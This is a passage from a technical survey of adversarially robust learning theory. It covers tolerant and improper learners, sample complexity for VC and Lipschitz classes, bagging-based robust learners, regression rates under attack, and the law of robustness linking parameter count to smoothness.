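For γ = 0.1 and k = 2, the small ball fills 0.8% of the large one, so η must be about 0.4%. The sample size depends on log N, not N, so it grows linearly with each of v, k and log(1/γ). The returned classifier is usually not in H, but it is a smoothed version of a member of H. Ashtiani and colleagues call this "almost proper".

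A tolerant learner must sometimes output a hypothesis outside H. Ashtiani and colleagues prove that, for Euclidean balls of every radius and in every dimension, there is a class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn tolerantly. This holds for every γ up to any chosen limit, even when some hypothesis has zero robust error at the larger radius.

A simplified construction shows the obstacle. Take 200 widely separated inputs, all labelled +1. For every choice of 100 of them, let H contain a hypothesis that is −1 at one tiny spot near each chosen input and +1 everywhere else. No two hypotheses share a spot, so the VC dimension is 1. If the data are uniform on 100 of the inputs, the hypothesis with spots near the other 100 has zero robust error. A learner given 50 examples has seen at most 50 of the inputs that occur. It must return a hypothesis with spots near 100 of the 200 inputs,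 and on average these include at least a third of the inputs that occur, so its expected robust error is at least 1/3. Larger versions of the construction make any fixed sample size insufficient. A majority vote over a small ball removes the spots and leaves the correct answer, +1 everywhere.

This obstacle does not arise for Lipschitz functions because they cannot have deep, narrow dips. On a line, a dip of depth 1 in an L-Lipschitz function is at least 2/L wide at the top. This is why the bicriteria lemma holds for proper learners.

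Tolerance is no longer necessary to keep sample sizes small. In *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) prove that robust learning with γ = 0 needs at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning, whatever the perturbation sets. When the older tolerant algorithms appeared, the best known bounds without tolerance could be exponential in the VC dimension. The new learner is improper, and its basic version takes a majority vote over robust empirical risk minimisers trained on all 2ⁿ subsets of the sample, whereas the tolerant learner of 2025 trains only one minimiser.

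## How many samples robust learning needs

The number of examples in Hanneke and Shaeiri's theorem depends on the VC dimension, which is infinite for classifiers with Lipschitz scores. However small the Lipschitz limit L is, McShane's formula can construct a score function with any pattern of signs on any finite set of distinct points, as long as the scores at those points are close enough to zero. To find how many examples a learner needs, we therefore have to measure how much the scores can vary as well as which signs they can take.

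### How many Lipschitz functions there are

The fat-shattering dimension measures both. In the definition used in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability of Real-Valued Functions* (Attias and Hanneke, 2024), a class γ-shatters the points x₁, …, xₘ if there are levels r₁, …, rₘ such that, for every labelling of the points as "high" or "low", some f in the class has f(xᵢ) ≥ rᵢ + γ at the high points and f(xᵢ) ≤ rᵢ − γ at the low ones. The fat-shattering dimension at scale γ is the size of the largest set that the class γ-shatters.

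For L-Lipschitz functions with values in [−1, 1] and γ ≤ 1, we can compute it exactly.

1. Suppose the class γ-shatters a set containing xᵢ and xⱼ. One function then has f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ) ≥ rᵢ − rⱼ + 2γ, and another has f(xⱼ) − f(xᵢ) ≥ rⱼ − rᵢ + 2γ. At least one of the right-hand sides is 2γ or more, so d(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≥ 2γ/L.
2. Conversely, if all points are at least 2γ/L apart, any pattern of values ±γ is L-Lipschitz on them, and McShane's formula extends it to the whole space.

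The dimension is therefore the largest number of points that are all at least 2γ/L apart. In the unit cube with d coordinates, where distance is the largest difference in any coordinate, this number is (1 + ⌊L/(2γ)⌋)ᵈ, which a grid achieves. For L = 1 and γ = 0.05, it is 11 when d = 1, 121 when d = 2 and about 26 billion when d = 10.

The covering number N(η) is the smallest number of functions such that every function in the class is within η of one of them at every input. It is at least 2ᵐ if the class shatters m points at a scale above η, because functions with different patterns are then too far apart to share an approximation. More and colleagues prove an upper bound by writing each function as a list of rounded values:

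1. Choose m points such that every input is within η/(8L) of one of them, and link nearby points into a tree.
2. Round the function at each chosen point to a multiple of η/4.
3. Linked points are at most η/(4L) apart, so the function changes by at most η/4 between them. Given the rounded value at one end of a link, at most five values are possible at the other.
4. Two functions with the same list differ by at most η/2 everywhere, so one function per list is enough.

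This gives at most (2 + 8/η)·5^(m−1) lists. On the interval [0, 1], with L = 1 and η = 0.1, m is 81 and ln N(η) is at most about 133. In d dimensions, m and ln N(η) both have order (L/η)ᵈ, because the cube divides into about (L/η)ᵈ cells of width η/L. The function changes little within a cell, and its value in one cell leaves only a few options for its value in the next.

Using a smaller class of Lipschitz functions would not avoid this growth if the class still had to approximate all the others. Hong and colleagues prove that if a class of L-Lipschitz functions approximates every bounded L-Lipschitz function to within η, its fat-shattering dimension is at least of this order.

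### From cells to error

A learner with far fewer examples than cells has to guess in most of them. Let M grid points, at pairwise distance 2γ/L, be equally likely inputs, and let a coin toss set the label at each point to γ or −γ. Some L-Lipschitz function fits all the labels, so E(L) = 0. But a learner with M/2 examples has no information about at least half of the labels, and its expected error on each of those is at least γ whatever it predicts. Its expected risk is therefore at least γ/2.

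For an upper bound we use chaining, which approximates each function by a sequence of finer and finer covers. The sampling error from the step at scale η is about

η·√(ln N(η)/n), which is about η·√((L/η)ᵈ/n).

For d = 1 the coarse scales contribute most, and the total error has order √(L/n). For d ≥ 3 the contribution grows as η shrinks, so it is best to stop refining when it equals η itself. This happens when (L/η)ᵈ = n, which gives an error of order

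L·n^(−1/d).

At d = 2 there is an extra logarithmic factor. For d = 10 and L = 1, an error of 0.1 requires ten billion examples, while a million examples give an error of 0.25. Halving the target error multiplies the number of examples by 1,024, and halving L reduces it by the same factor.

These figures omit constants that can grow exponentially with d. The grid argument gives a much smaller lower bound for the same case. There are 59,049 points whose coordinates are all 0, 0.5 or 1, so with 29,000 examples the expected risk is still at least 0.125. The true requirement could be far below ten billion, but it still grows exponentially with d. If the data have a low doubling dimension k, k replaces d in the exponent.

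### The upper and lower envelopes

An adversary hardly changes this count for Lipschitz functions in Euclidean space. Let f⁺(x) be the highest value of f within distance ρ of x, and f⁻(x) the lowest. More and colleagues show that these two envelopes are themselves L-Lipschitz:

1. Let u be a move of length at most ρ. The points x + u and x′ + u are as far apart as x and x′, so f(x + u) ≤ f(x′ + u) + L·d(x, x′) ≤ f⁺(x′) + L·d(x, x′).
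2. Taking the largest value over u gives f⁺(x) ≤ f⁺(x′) + L·d(x, x′). Exchanging x and x′ completes the proof for f⁺, and applying it to −f gives the result for f⁻.
3. All values of f in the ball lie between f⁻(x) and f⁺(x), and |t − y| is largest at one end of an interval. The worst loss in the ball is therefore max(|f⁺(x) − y|, |f⁻(x) − y|).

For f(x) = 3x and ρ = 0.1, the envelopes are 3x + 0.3 and 3x − 0.3. If y = 3x, both losses are 0.3.

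The robust loss of one L-Lipschitz function is thus the larger of the ordinary losses of two L-Lipschitz functions. If N(η) functions cover the class, the N(η)² pairs of them cover the robust losses. Squaring the size of the cover doubles its logarithm. Since the chaining bound depends only on ln N(η)/n, where n is the number of examples, twice as many examples give the same guarantee for the robust loss as for the ordinary loss.

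More and colleagues state the result for Rademacher complexity, which is the average, over random signs sᵢ, of the largest value of (1/n)Σ sᵢ·(loss on example i) in the class. They write max(u, v) as (u + v + |u − v|)/2 and find that the complexity at most doubles. This result is weaker on sample size than the one from covers, because when the error falls as n^(−1/d), offsetting the factor of two takes 2ᵈ times as many examples.

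The envelope argument also works when the adversary can move inputs outside the region where the data lie. If the data lie along a curve in the space of million-pixel images, the envelopes are Lipschitz functions on that curve, so the relevant dimension is 1 even though the perturbed images fill a million dimensions.

Step 1, however, moves the whole ball from x to x′, which isn't possible in every metric space. Let the space consist of the points 0, 0.1 and 1.1 on the real line, with ρ = 1 and f(x) = x. The adversary can reach 0.1 from 0 but not 1.1, so f⁺(0) = 0.1. It can reach 1.1 from 0.1, so f⁺(0.1) = 1.1. The upper envelope rises by 1 over a distance of 0.1, ten times as steeply as f. The shift that takes 0.1 to 1.1 would take 0 to 1, which isn't in the space.

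A larger example shows that the constant factor can then disappear. Suppose 1,000 equally likely inputs, all with label 0, lie at distance 0.01 from each other. Each input also has a private neighbour at distance 1, and all other distances follow the shortest route through these points. Let L = 1 and ρ = 1. A 1-Lipschitz function varies by at most 0.01 over the inputs, so ordinary learning is easy. But the function can be 0 at every input and either 0 or 1 at each private neighbour. After 100 examples, a robust empirical risk minimiser could return a function that is 0 at every input and at the sampled inputs' neighbours, but 1 at all other neighbours. Its robust risk is 0 on the sample, while its true robust risk is at least 0.9. The general bound R(f) + Lρ still holds, but it equals 1 here.

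A different cover works in every metric space and doesn't require moving balls. If f and g differ by at most η at every point the adversary can reach, their robust losses also differ by at most η. Robust learning then needs about as many examples as ordinary learning over all the reachable points. In the last example, the reachable points include the private neighbours, where the function can take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns of values.

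### Classes of finite VC dimension

General classifiers need not change slowly, so neither argument applies to them. Their sample sizes depend on the VC dimension v of the class, which is the largest number of points the class can label in every possible way. Without an adversary, a learner needs about v/ε examples to reach error ε if some hypothesis in the class is perfect. In the agnostic case, where there may be no perfect hypothesis, it needs about v/ε² examples to come within ε of the lowest error in the class. Ordinary empirical risk minimisation needs close to these numbers of examples.

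Robust empirical risk minimisation can fail completely. In 2019 Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro proved that for some class of VC dimension 1 and some choice of perturbation sets, no proper learner succeeds, even when one hypothesis has zero robust risk. This result covers robust empirical risk minimisation because it is a proper method. The failure has the same cause as in the previous section's example with 200 inputs, where each hypothesis is wrong in tiny regions near inputs that the learner may not have seen.

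Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro also found an improper learner that always works, but their bound on its sample size grows as v·v*, up to logarithmic factors. The dual VC dimension, v*, is the size of the largest set of hypotheses that can produce every pattern of answers as the input varies. It can be as large as 2^(v+1) − 1, though for many natural classes, such as half-spaces, it is about equal to v.

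In August 2026, Montasser closed the exponential gap for the case where some hypothesis is perfect. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* proves that order (v + log(1/δ))/ε examples are enough, the same as without an adversary. The learner uses bagging (Breiman, 1996), which trains many robust minimisers on random resamples of the data and returns their majority vote. In September, Hanneke and Shaeiri proved the same result with a different resampling scheme and also obtained the optimal agnostic rate, (v + log(1/δ))/ε².

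A vote helps because the adversary must choose one point z that fools at least half of the minimisers. Against a single minimiser, it only has to find a point where that hypothesis is wrong. In the 200-input example, no two hypotheses are wrong at the same point, so a vote can go wrong only if at least half of the resamples lead to the same hypothesis.

### The counting argument

Hanneke and Shaeiri train a minimiser on each of the 2ⁿ subsets of the sample and take a vote over them. They call this binomial bagging, since a random subset keeps each example with probability 1/2. The analysis leaves out one example at a time, forms the vote from the others and tests it on the omitted example. If some hypothesis is robustly correct on the whole sample, the number q of omitted examples on which the vote makes a robust error is at most 60v.

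1. For each failed example i, fix a point zᵢ within the adversary's reach at which the vote is wrong. Half of all subsets omit example i, and at least half of the minimisers trained on them are wrong at zᵢ. These make up at least a quarter of all 2ⁿ minimisers.
2. On average, then, a minimiser is wrong at q/4 or more of the chosen points. At least one subset in 16 must give a minimiser that is wrong at q/5 or more, since otherwise the average would be lower.
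3. By a standard result called Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension v can label q points in at most (eq/v)ᵛ ways when q ≥ v. Some single pattern with at least q/5 errors therefore comes from at least 2ⁿ/(16·(eq/v)ᵛ) subsets.
4. A robust minimiser is correct throughout the ball around every example it was trained on. If it is wrong at zᵢ, its subset does not contain example i. All the subsets behind the pattern in step 3 therefore omit the same q/5 or more examples, and at most 2^(n − q/5) subsets do that.
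5. Comparing the two counts gives 2^(q/5) ≤ 16·(eq/v)ᵛ. The left side grows exponentially in q and the right side only as a power of q, so the inequality fails once q reaches 60v.

For v = 1 it already fails at q = 57. The size and shape of the perturbation sets do not affect the count, because the proof uses only one point per example. Since the examples are independent draws from one distribution, a vote trained on n − 1 of them has an expected robust risk of at most 60v/n. For v = 10, this bound reaches a target of 0.01 at n = 60,000.

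To get a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ, Hanneke and Shaeiri combine the votes from initial segments of the sample, from a quarter of its length upwards. In the agnostic case minimisers can be wrong on their own training examples, so step 4 breaks down and a majority may be the wrong threshold. The learner instead records what share of the minimisers answers +1 at each input and chooses the threshold on separate data. Its robust risk exceeds the lowest one in the class, R*, by at most a constant times

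√(R*·(v + log(1/δ))/n) + (v + log(1/δ))/n.

When R* is close to zero, the excess falls nearly as 1/n instead of 1/√n.

Some classes also allow a proper learner, because they contain a substitute for the majority vote. Suppose that for any finite collection of hypotheses, the class has a member that agrees with the majority wherever less than a fraction 1/k of the collection disagrees with the majority. Hanneke and Shaeiri's proper learner then uses on the order of (k·v·log k + log(1/δ))/ε examples. In the 200-input example, the majority vote is +1 on every input, which is not true of any hypothesis in the class.

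### The price in computation

Training all 2ⁿ minimisers is infeasible, but Montasser proves that a random selection of order v* + log(1/δ) of them is enough, and these can run in parallel. In the worst case, a learner needs at least v* calls to the robust minimiser, however much data it has. For every v, Montasser constructs classes with v* = 2^(v+1) − 1 on which any learner that makes at most v* − 1 calls has a robust risk above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3. Avoiding this failure takes at least 2,047 calls for v = 10 and about two million for v = 20.

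The proof has three parts:

1. The class has so many hypotheses that the sample leaves a large number of candidates, and the calls are unlikely to return the perfect one.
2. The learner's v* − 1 hypotheses can be split into two groups of at most 2ᵛ − 1 each. For any such split, the class has a pair of inputs on which each returned hypothesis gives the same answer twice, while the perfect hypothesis answers +1 on one and −1 on the other.
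3. A random relabelling conceals which input of the pair is which. The adversary presents the one that matches the true label, so the learner can only guess.

One more hypothesis would make the split impossible. Ordinary learning has no such barrier, and according to Montasser, a majority vote over three independently trained minimisers already achieves its optimal sample complexity. For VC classes, robustness therefore requires no more examples, up to a constant factor, but it does require more computation.

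### Real-valued classes

Attias and Hanneke answer the corresponding question for functions with values in [0, 1] and arbitrary perturbation sets. A class is robustly learnable if its fat-shattering dimension is finite at every scale. Under absolute loss their learner needs about

fat(ε)·fat*(ε)/ε²

examples, up to logarithmic factors, where fat* is the dual fat-shattering dimension. It trains an ensemble and predicts with the median.

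The usual tool for such results is boosting, which improves a learner by giving more weight to the examples it gets wrong. But a real-valued function can have the same error on every example, in which case changing the weights achieves nothing. Attias and Hanneke avoid this by giving each example its own error threshold, based on the best function's error on that example.

In general fat* can be exponential in fat, but for Lipschitz functions it is at most the base-2 logarithm of fat. Suppose 2ᵐ inputs produce all 2ᵐ patterns on m functions at scale γ. For any two of these inputs, at least one of the functions takes values at least 2γ apart, so the inputs are at least 2γ/L apart. The number of inputs this far apart is at most fat, so 2ᵐ is at most fat. In the earlier case, where fat is 26 billion, fat* is at most 34. For Lipschitz functions with d ≥ 3, chaining still gives a better bound,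 by a factor of about 1/ε². The theorem of Attias and Hanneke is more useful for classes that have no small uniform cover, such as functions with jumps.

They also show that convex classes, such as the L-Lipschitz functions, are properly learnable, although with a larger bound, of order fat³·fat*/ε⁵. Their proper learner returns the average of an ensemble, which stays in the class if the class is convex. The negative result of 2019 can hold for hypotheses with values 0 and 1 because these generally do not form a convex class.

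### When a particular distribution costs more

In 2018 Schmidt and colleagues proved that robust learning can need many more examples than ordinary learning, which seems to contradict the 2026 theorems. In one version of their model, the label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The input x has d = 10,000 coordinates and equals y·θ plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation 5 in each coordinate, where θ is an unknown vector of 1s and −1s. The learner computes w, the average of yᵢxᵢ over its examples, and predicts the sign of w·x. The adversary may change every coordinate of the input by 0.5.

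| Examples | Ordinary error | Robust error | Average margin divided by L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.01% | nearly 100% | 0.25 |
| 10 | nearly 0 | 0.4% | 0.66 |
| Unlimited (w = θ) | nearly 0 | nearly 0 | 1 |

One example is enough for ordinary accuracy because the errors in the 10,000 coordinates of w largely cancel in the sum w·x. The adversary can prevent this cancellation by moving every coordinate of x in the harmful direction. Under this distance, the Lipschitz constant of w·x is the sum of |wⱼ|, so every error in w contributes to it. More examples reduce both the errors and the constant.

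Schmidt and colleagues proved that every learner needs extra examples to achieve robust accuracy. If the noise grows in proportion to d^(1/4), one example is still enough for ordinary accuracy, but robust accuracy requires a number of examples that grows as √d, up to a logarithmic factor.

The two results are compatible because they compare different quantities. Linear classifiers of this kind have VC dimension d, so a guarantee for every distribution requires order d/ε² examples with or without an adversary. On Schmidt's distribution, ordinary learning needs extremely few examples. Robust learning needs more, on the order of √d, but this is still far below d. Under the theorems of 2026, the worst distribution is no harder for a robust learner than for an ordinary one, but there can still be a large gap on an easy distribution. Image data may well be easy in this sense. As Montasser notes,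 Schmidt and colleagues also observed that adversarially trained networks can have low robust error on the training set and high robust error on new images.

### Regression under attack

All these bounds compare a learner with the best function in a class. Statisticians often assume instead that labels equal a smooth function f* plus noise, and study the minimax rate, the smallest error that any estimator can guarantee for every such f*. Here the error is the distance between the prediction and f*(x), not the noisy label.

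Peng and Yang (2024), in *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric regression under adversarial attacks*, start with the case where f* is known exactly. The adversary could have moved an observed point z from any x within ρ of it, so the correct value f*(x) can lie anywhere between the lower and upper envelopes of f* at z. The best prediction is the midpoint, and its worst error is half the range. This error is at most Lρ if f* is L-Lipschitz, but if f* has a jump, it is at least half the height of the jump for every ρ > 0.

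When f* is unknown, Peng and Yang estimate it in the usual way and then take the midpoint of the estimate's envelopes. On average, the largest error over all inputs is at most the ordinary error plus the error of the ideal predictor. No estimator's error can be smaller than either term, so the method is within a factor of two of the best possible when the ordinary estimate is optimal.

For the mean squared error, *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* shows that the minimax rate for Lipschitz functions is

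ρ² + n^(−2/(d+2)).

Ignoring constants, a root-mean-square error of 0.1 in ten dimensions takes 10¹² examples, plus a perturbation radius below 0.1. The attack does not change the rate until ρ exceeds n^(−1/(d+2)), which for a million examples is about 0.03 when d = 2 and 0.3 when d = 10. A smoother f*, with several bounded derivatives, lowers this threshold. The ordinary error then falls faster, but f* can still change by an amount proportional to ρ. An optimal estimator divides the cube into cells and fits a polynomial in each, and under a strong attack the cells must be about as wide as ρ. (For classification, the rates also depend on the geometry of the decision boundary, as Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, show.)

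Many neural networks fit their training labels almost exactly, noise included. Without an adversary this need not hurt the rate, because a function can pass through the noisy labels in narrow spikes and follow a good estimate everywhere else. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, prove that under attack it does hurt. If the labels have Gaussian noise and the fit is exact, or within a fixed multiple of the noise level, then for small nρᵈ the best possible rate becomes

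ρ² + n^(−2/(d+2)) + nρᵈ.

The new term is, up to a constant, the probability that a sample point lies within ρ of a random input. The adversary moves the input onto that sample point, where the function returns the noisy label. With a million examples and d = 2, the attack now starts to affect the rate at ρ = 0.00003 instead of 0.03.

Once nρᵈ reaches order 1, the error no longer tends to zero. Beyond that it grows as log(nρᵈ), because a ball with more sample points tends to contain a larger extreme of the noise. At a fixed radius, collecting more data then makes an interpolating estimator worse, until it performs worse than always predicting 0. Peng and Yang call this the curse of sample size. More dimensions reduce the problem, since sample points are further apart. The result covers every function that fits the noisy labels this closely, so changing the network architecture cannot avoid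 the problem. The extra term vanishes when labels are exact.

Their simulations show the effect on 80 sample points from f*(x) = x³ − x on [−2, 2], with noise of variance 0.5. The table gives the median squared error over 100 runs. At ρ = 0.05, an input has on average two sample points within distance ρ.

| Estimator | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial, no interpolation | 0.072 | 0.158 |
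| Same, but within 0.91 of every label | 0.072 | 0.203 |
| Same, but within 0.3 of every label | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Local polynomial with exact fit | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.534 | 0.959 |
| Smallest-norm neural network with exact fit | 0.823 | 2.639 |

The estimators in the first three rows differ only at the 80 sample inputs. A random test input almost never equals one of these, so the ordinary errors are the same, but an adversary can move the test input onto one. Fitting to within 0.91 does little harm because most of the noise is smaller than that. In general, a tolerance of order √(log n) does not worsen the rate, since the largest noise among n examples is about that size.

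## Fitting noisy labels with a smooth function

A function that passes through noisy labels has to change quickly between them. How steep it must be depends on how close together the training inputs are and, for a family such as neural networks, on the number of parameters.

The loss is squared error. Let g(x) denote the average label at x, and let σ² denote the noise level, which is the average squared distance between a label and g(x). The ordinary risk is R(f) = σ² + E[(f(x) − g(x))²], so no function has ordinary risk below σ². But the empirical risk R̂(f) on the training sample can be much lower, because f can fit the noise in the labels. We say that f fits below the noise if R̂(f) ≤ σ² − ε for some ε > 0.

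### Close pairs with opposite labels

Divide the unit cube with d coordinates into mᵈ small cubes of side 1/m, and measure distance by the largest difference in any coordinate. Among n = 2mᵈ points we can always find at least mᵈ/2 separate pairs that share a small cube. If coin tosses set the labels to +1 or −1, about half of these pairs have opposite labels. Their members are at most 1/m apart, so a function that fits both labels has

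L ≥ 2m = 2·(n/2)^(1/d).

With 20,000 points in two dimensions, L must be at least 200. With 2,048 points in ten dimensions, L must be at least 4, and raising that bound to 6 takes 118,098 points.

Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, prove the same growth for approximate fits when d ≥ 3. If the training loss of f is at least ε below the noise level, its risk on new data exceeds its training loss by at least ε. The chaining bound from the previous section limits this excess to order L·n^(−1/d), so L must be at least of order ε·n^(1/d). The argument works for every distribution on a bounded region and every kind of function. However, the constants are poor. For d = 10 and ε = 1, the stated lower bound on L exceeds 1 only with more than 10²⁹ examples. The order cannot be improved, because n points can lie about n^(−1/d) apart, and a function with L of order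 n^(1/d) can then fit any labels.

Wu and colleagues conclude that more data can hurt robustness, and suggest discarding some of it when a dataset is very large relative to its dimension. That advice makes sense only for a learner that fits the noise. The function g has an average loss of about σ² on any large sample, and its Lipschitz constant does not depend on n.

### The law of robustness

For images, the close-pairs argument puts almost no constraint on L. With 60,000 examples in 784 dimensions, n^(1/d) is only 1.01. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are nearly always more than 1 apart, so we can place a cone of height yᵢ and radius 1/2 at each training input without any overlap. The resulting function fits every label and has L = 2. Storing it takes n(d + 1) numbers, which is 47 million here, whereas a model with about n parameters can usually fit n labels.

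Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that this cost is unavoidable under the following assumptions:

- **Data.** The n examples are independent draws from one distribution, with labels in [−1, 1] and σ² > 0.
- **Bounded parameters.** A vector w of p real numbers determines each function f_w in the family. The set of allowed vectors has diameter at most W, and moving w by a distance t changes the output by at most Jt at every input.
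- **Isoperimetry.** For some constant c, every bounded L-Lipschitz function f satisfies P[ |f(x) − E f| ≥ t ] ≤ 2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²)) for all t ≥ 0. Lipschitz functions therefore rarely stray more than a few times L√(c/d) from their mean. The inputs may also come from a mixture of k such distributions.
- **Size.** The sample satisfies nε² ≥ 10⁴·k·log(8k/δ), and d is at least a constant times cL²σ²/ε².

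With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the family that fits below the noise by ε then has

L ≥ constant · (ε/σ) · √( nd / (c·(p·log(1 + 60WJ/ε) + log(4/δ))) ).

If W and J grow no faster than a power of n and d, the bound is of order √(nd/p), up to logarithmic factors. Keeping L constant then requires p of order nd. Isoperimetry holds for Gaussian inputs with variance 1/d in each coordinate, and for uniform inputs on a sphere or on a cube of diameter 1.

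The proof shows that any fixed smooth function is extremely unlikely to match the noise, and that a small family has too few functions for a match to become likely.

1. Write yᵢ = g(xᵢ) + zᵢ, where zᵢ is the noise. Expanding the square shows that, except on rare samples, a function that fits below the noise by ε must have (1/n)Σ f(xᵢ)zᵢ ≥ ε/4.
2. Fix an L-Lipschitz f before drawing the data. By isoperimetry, f(xᵢ) is nearly constant. A constant cannot match the noise, because the zᵢ average to almost zero, so the match has to come from the small deviations of f from its mean. The chance that these contribute ε/8 or more is at most 2·exp(−ε²nd/(10⁴cL²)).
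3. Cover the L-Lipschitz members of the family by at most (1 + 60WJ/ε)ᵖ of them, so that every member is within ε/8 of one in the cover.
4. The chance that any function in the cover succeeds is at most the size of the cover times the chance in step 2. This product is tiny unless L is at least of order ε√(nd/p), up to the logarithm.

A finer estimate in step 2 improves ε to ε/σ.

A Lipschitz constant of order √(nd/p) is also achievable for p between roughly n and nd. Bubeck and Sellke project the inputs onto p/n dimensions and build bumps there. The projection multiplies distances by about √(p/(nd)), so the bumps must be steeper by a factor of about √(nd/p).

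### A numerical example

The table gives (ε/σ)·√(nd/p), without the constant and the logarithm, for n = 60,000 inputs drawn uniformly from the unit sphere in 784 dimensions, with two kinds of label. In the first, coin tosses set every label to ±1, so σ² = 1. In the second, the labels follow some rule but 3.3% are flipped, the error rate that Wu and colleagues cite for widely used datasets. A flip with probability q gives a variance of 4q(1 − q), so σ² is 0.128. For a perfect fit ε = σ², so ε/σ is 1 in the first case and 0.36 in the second.

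| Parameters p | Random labels | 3.3% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 28 | 10 |
| 600,000 | 8.9 | 3.2 |
| 6 million | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| 47 million | 1.0 | 0.36 |

Halving L takes four times as many parameters. These figures show how the bound scales and are not guarantees, because the omitted constant is small. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, gives a version with explicit constants:

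L ≥ (ε/512)·√(nd/(cQ)), where Q = p·log(48WJ/ε) + log(16/δ).

Peter also proves that fitting below the noise by ε requires Q > nε²/1024. Substituting this limit shows that the explicit bound cannot exceed √(d/c)/16, which is 1.75 for d = 784 and c = 1. Most pairs of points on the sphere are about 1.4 apart, so a single pair with labels +1 and −1 already forces L to be at least about 1.4. At this size, the explicit bound adds almost nothing to what two data points imply.

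### What follows for real models

The law applies only to models that fit the noise. If the labels are the first coordinate plus noise, f(x) = x₁ has L = 1, needs only 784 parameters and has an average loss of about σ² on any large sample. Without noise, it fits the labels perfectly. Bubeck and Sellke accept that a learner could avoid the law by stopping training when its loss reaches the noise level, and they cite experiments by Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) in which early stopping helped adversarially trained networks.

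A large L does not imply a large robust risk either. The law constrains only the steepest slope, and Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the labels while its average squared gradient is exponentially small. In the cone construction, a new input on the sphere lies about 1.4 from every training input, so an adversary with ρ = 0.1 cannot reach any cone. Narrowing the cones can make L arbitrarily large, but they remain out of the adversary's reach. This is consistent with the previous section's result on interpolation under attack, since the extra error there was proportional to nρᵈ, which is negligible for ρ = 0.1 and d = 784.

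The cones also show that a large, smooth model can fit every label and still be useless, since the cone model predicts 0 for almost every new input. More parameters do not guarantee smoothness either. Peter reports that Bombari and colleagues (2023) found that random-feature models, which train only the last layer of a network, stay non-robust at every size under their measure of sensitivity. A different simplified model of network training reached the law's level once p was of order nd.

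Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with experiments by Madry and colleagues on MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. Robust test accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters, and reached 95% at three million. If the images have an effective dimension between 15 and 150, nd is between one and ten million. For ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, the same reasoning suggests 10 to 100 billion parameters. Robustly trained networks had at most about a billion at the time.

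Bubeck and Sellke call this comparison highly speculative. The experiments measured test accuracy instead of L, and limited the largest change to any pixel instead of the Euclidean distance. Nobody knows the right dimension or noise level. Wu and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from similar figures. They argue that p of order n may be enough, because networks with 10 to 100 million parameters robustly fit ImageNet's ten million or so images. Without knowing the effective dimension, we cannot use such figures to tell whether p must be of order n or nd.

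### Weaker assumptions

Wu and colleagues also prove a bound that does without isoperimetry. For any distribution on the unit ball of any norm, a parameterised family that fits below the noise by ε has

L ≥ (ε/32)·√( n / (p·ln(36WJ/ε) + ln(2/δ)) ).

The dimension d drops out of the bound because, on a general distribution, an L-Lipschitz function can vary by order L instead of L/√d. The bound reaches order 1 at p ≈ n, so the proof does not rule out a smooth fit with about n parameters, but it does not show that one exists either. On isoperimetric inputs, a smooth fit to the noise still takes about nd parameters.

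The paper presents this bound as proving, for bounded weights, a conjecture by Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj on networks with one hidden layer. But the conjectured bound is √(n/m) for a network with m neurons. Such a network has about p = md parameters, so √(n/p) is smaller than the conjectured bound by a factor of √d.

*A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves the conjecture for ReLU and other piecewise-linear units, up to one logarithm and with no limit on the weights. The inputs are Gaussian or uniform on a sphere. A ReLU network with one hidden layer is linear except along m hyperplanes, where its slope jumps. At a typical point on one hyperplane, no other jump cancels this one, so each jump in an L-Lipschitz function is at most 2L. We can therefore rewrite the function with bounded coefficients, however large the original weights, and then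 cover the rewritten functions as before. On a sphere, the bound on each coefficient also depends on the hyperplane's position.

With another layer, the assumption of bounded parameters becomes necessary. Bubeck and Sellke construct a three-layer network with a single adjustable parameter, whose value selects one function from a family of 2^(2ᵈ). Every function in the family has L of order at most d^(3/2), yet with high probability one of them matches at least three quarters of the random labels on up to 2ᵈ/100 points. The law with p = 1 would require L of order √(nd), which is exponentially large in d when n = 2ᵈ/100. The network uses an activation function that nobody has written down explicitly, so the example shows a limit of the theorem more than a practical problem.

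Peter weakens isoperimetry itself. Inputs whose coordinates follow independent Laplace distributions violate it, because large deviations are too common. Peter proves that the explicit bound above still holds when the chance of a deviation t falls only exponentially in t, provided that Q ≤ 61n. This condition excludes the largest models, since Q is greater than p and a smooth fit is supposed to need p ≈ nd. Without the condition, the bound becomes

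L ≥ (ε/64)·√(d/c)·n/(n + Q),

which falls to order 1 when Q is about n√d. For such inputs we therefore know only that a smooth fit needs about 28 parameters per example when d = 784, instead of 784. Some loss is unavoidable: Peter constructs Laplace inputs and a family with Q > 2²⁸·n for which the original bound fails and the weaker one has the right order.

### Small robust training loss, large robust test loss

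Bubeck and Sellke describe the relation between training fit, Lipschitz constant and robust error on new data as "a fantastic open problem". More and colleagues prove one link. The bound for squared loss from earlier gives R̂_ρ(f) ≤ (√R̂(f) + Lρ)² on the training sample, while on new data R_ρ(f) is at least σ². Hence

R_ρ(f) − R̂_ρ(f) ≥ σ² − (√R̂(f) + Lρ)².

Suppose σ² = 0.25, the training loss is 0.04, L = 1 and ρ = 0.1. The robust training loss is at most 0.09, but the robust test loss is at least 0.25. If the training loss of f is ε below the noise variance σ², the gap between robust test and training loss must be positive whenever Lρ < σ − √(σ² − ε), which is 0.3 in this example. A smooth function that has fitted the noise therefore looks robust on its training sample but does worse on new data.

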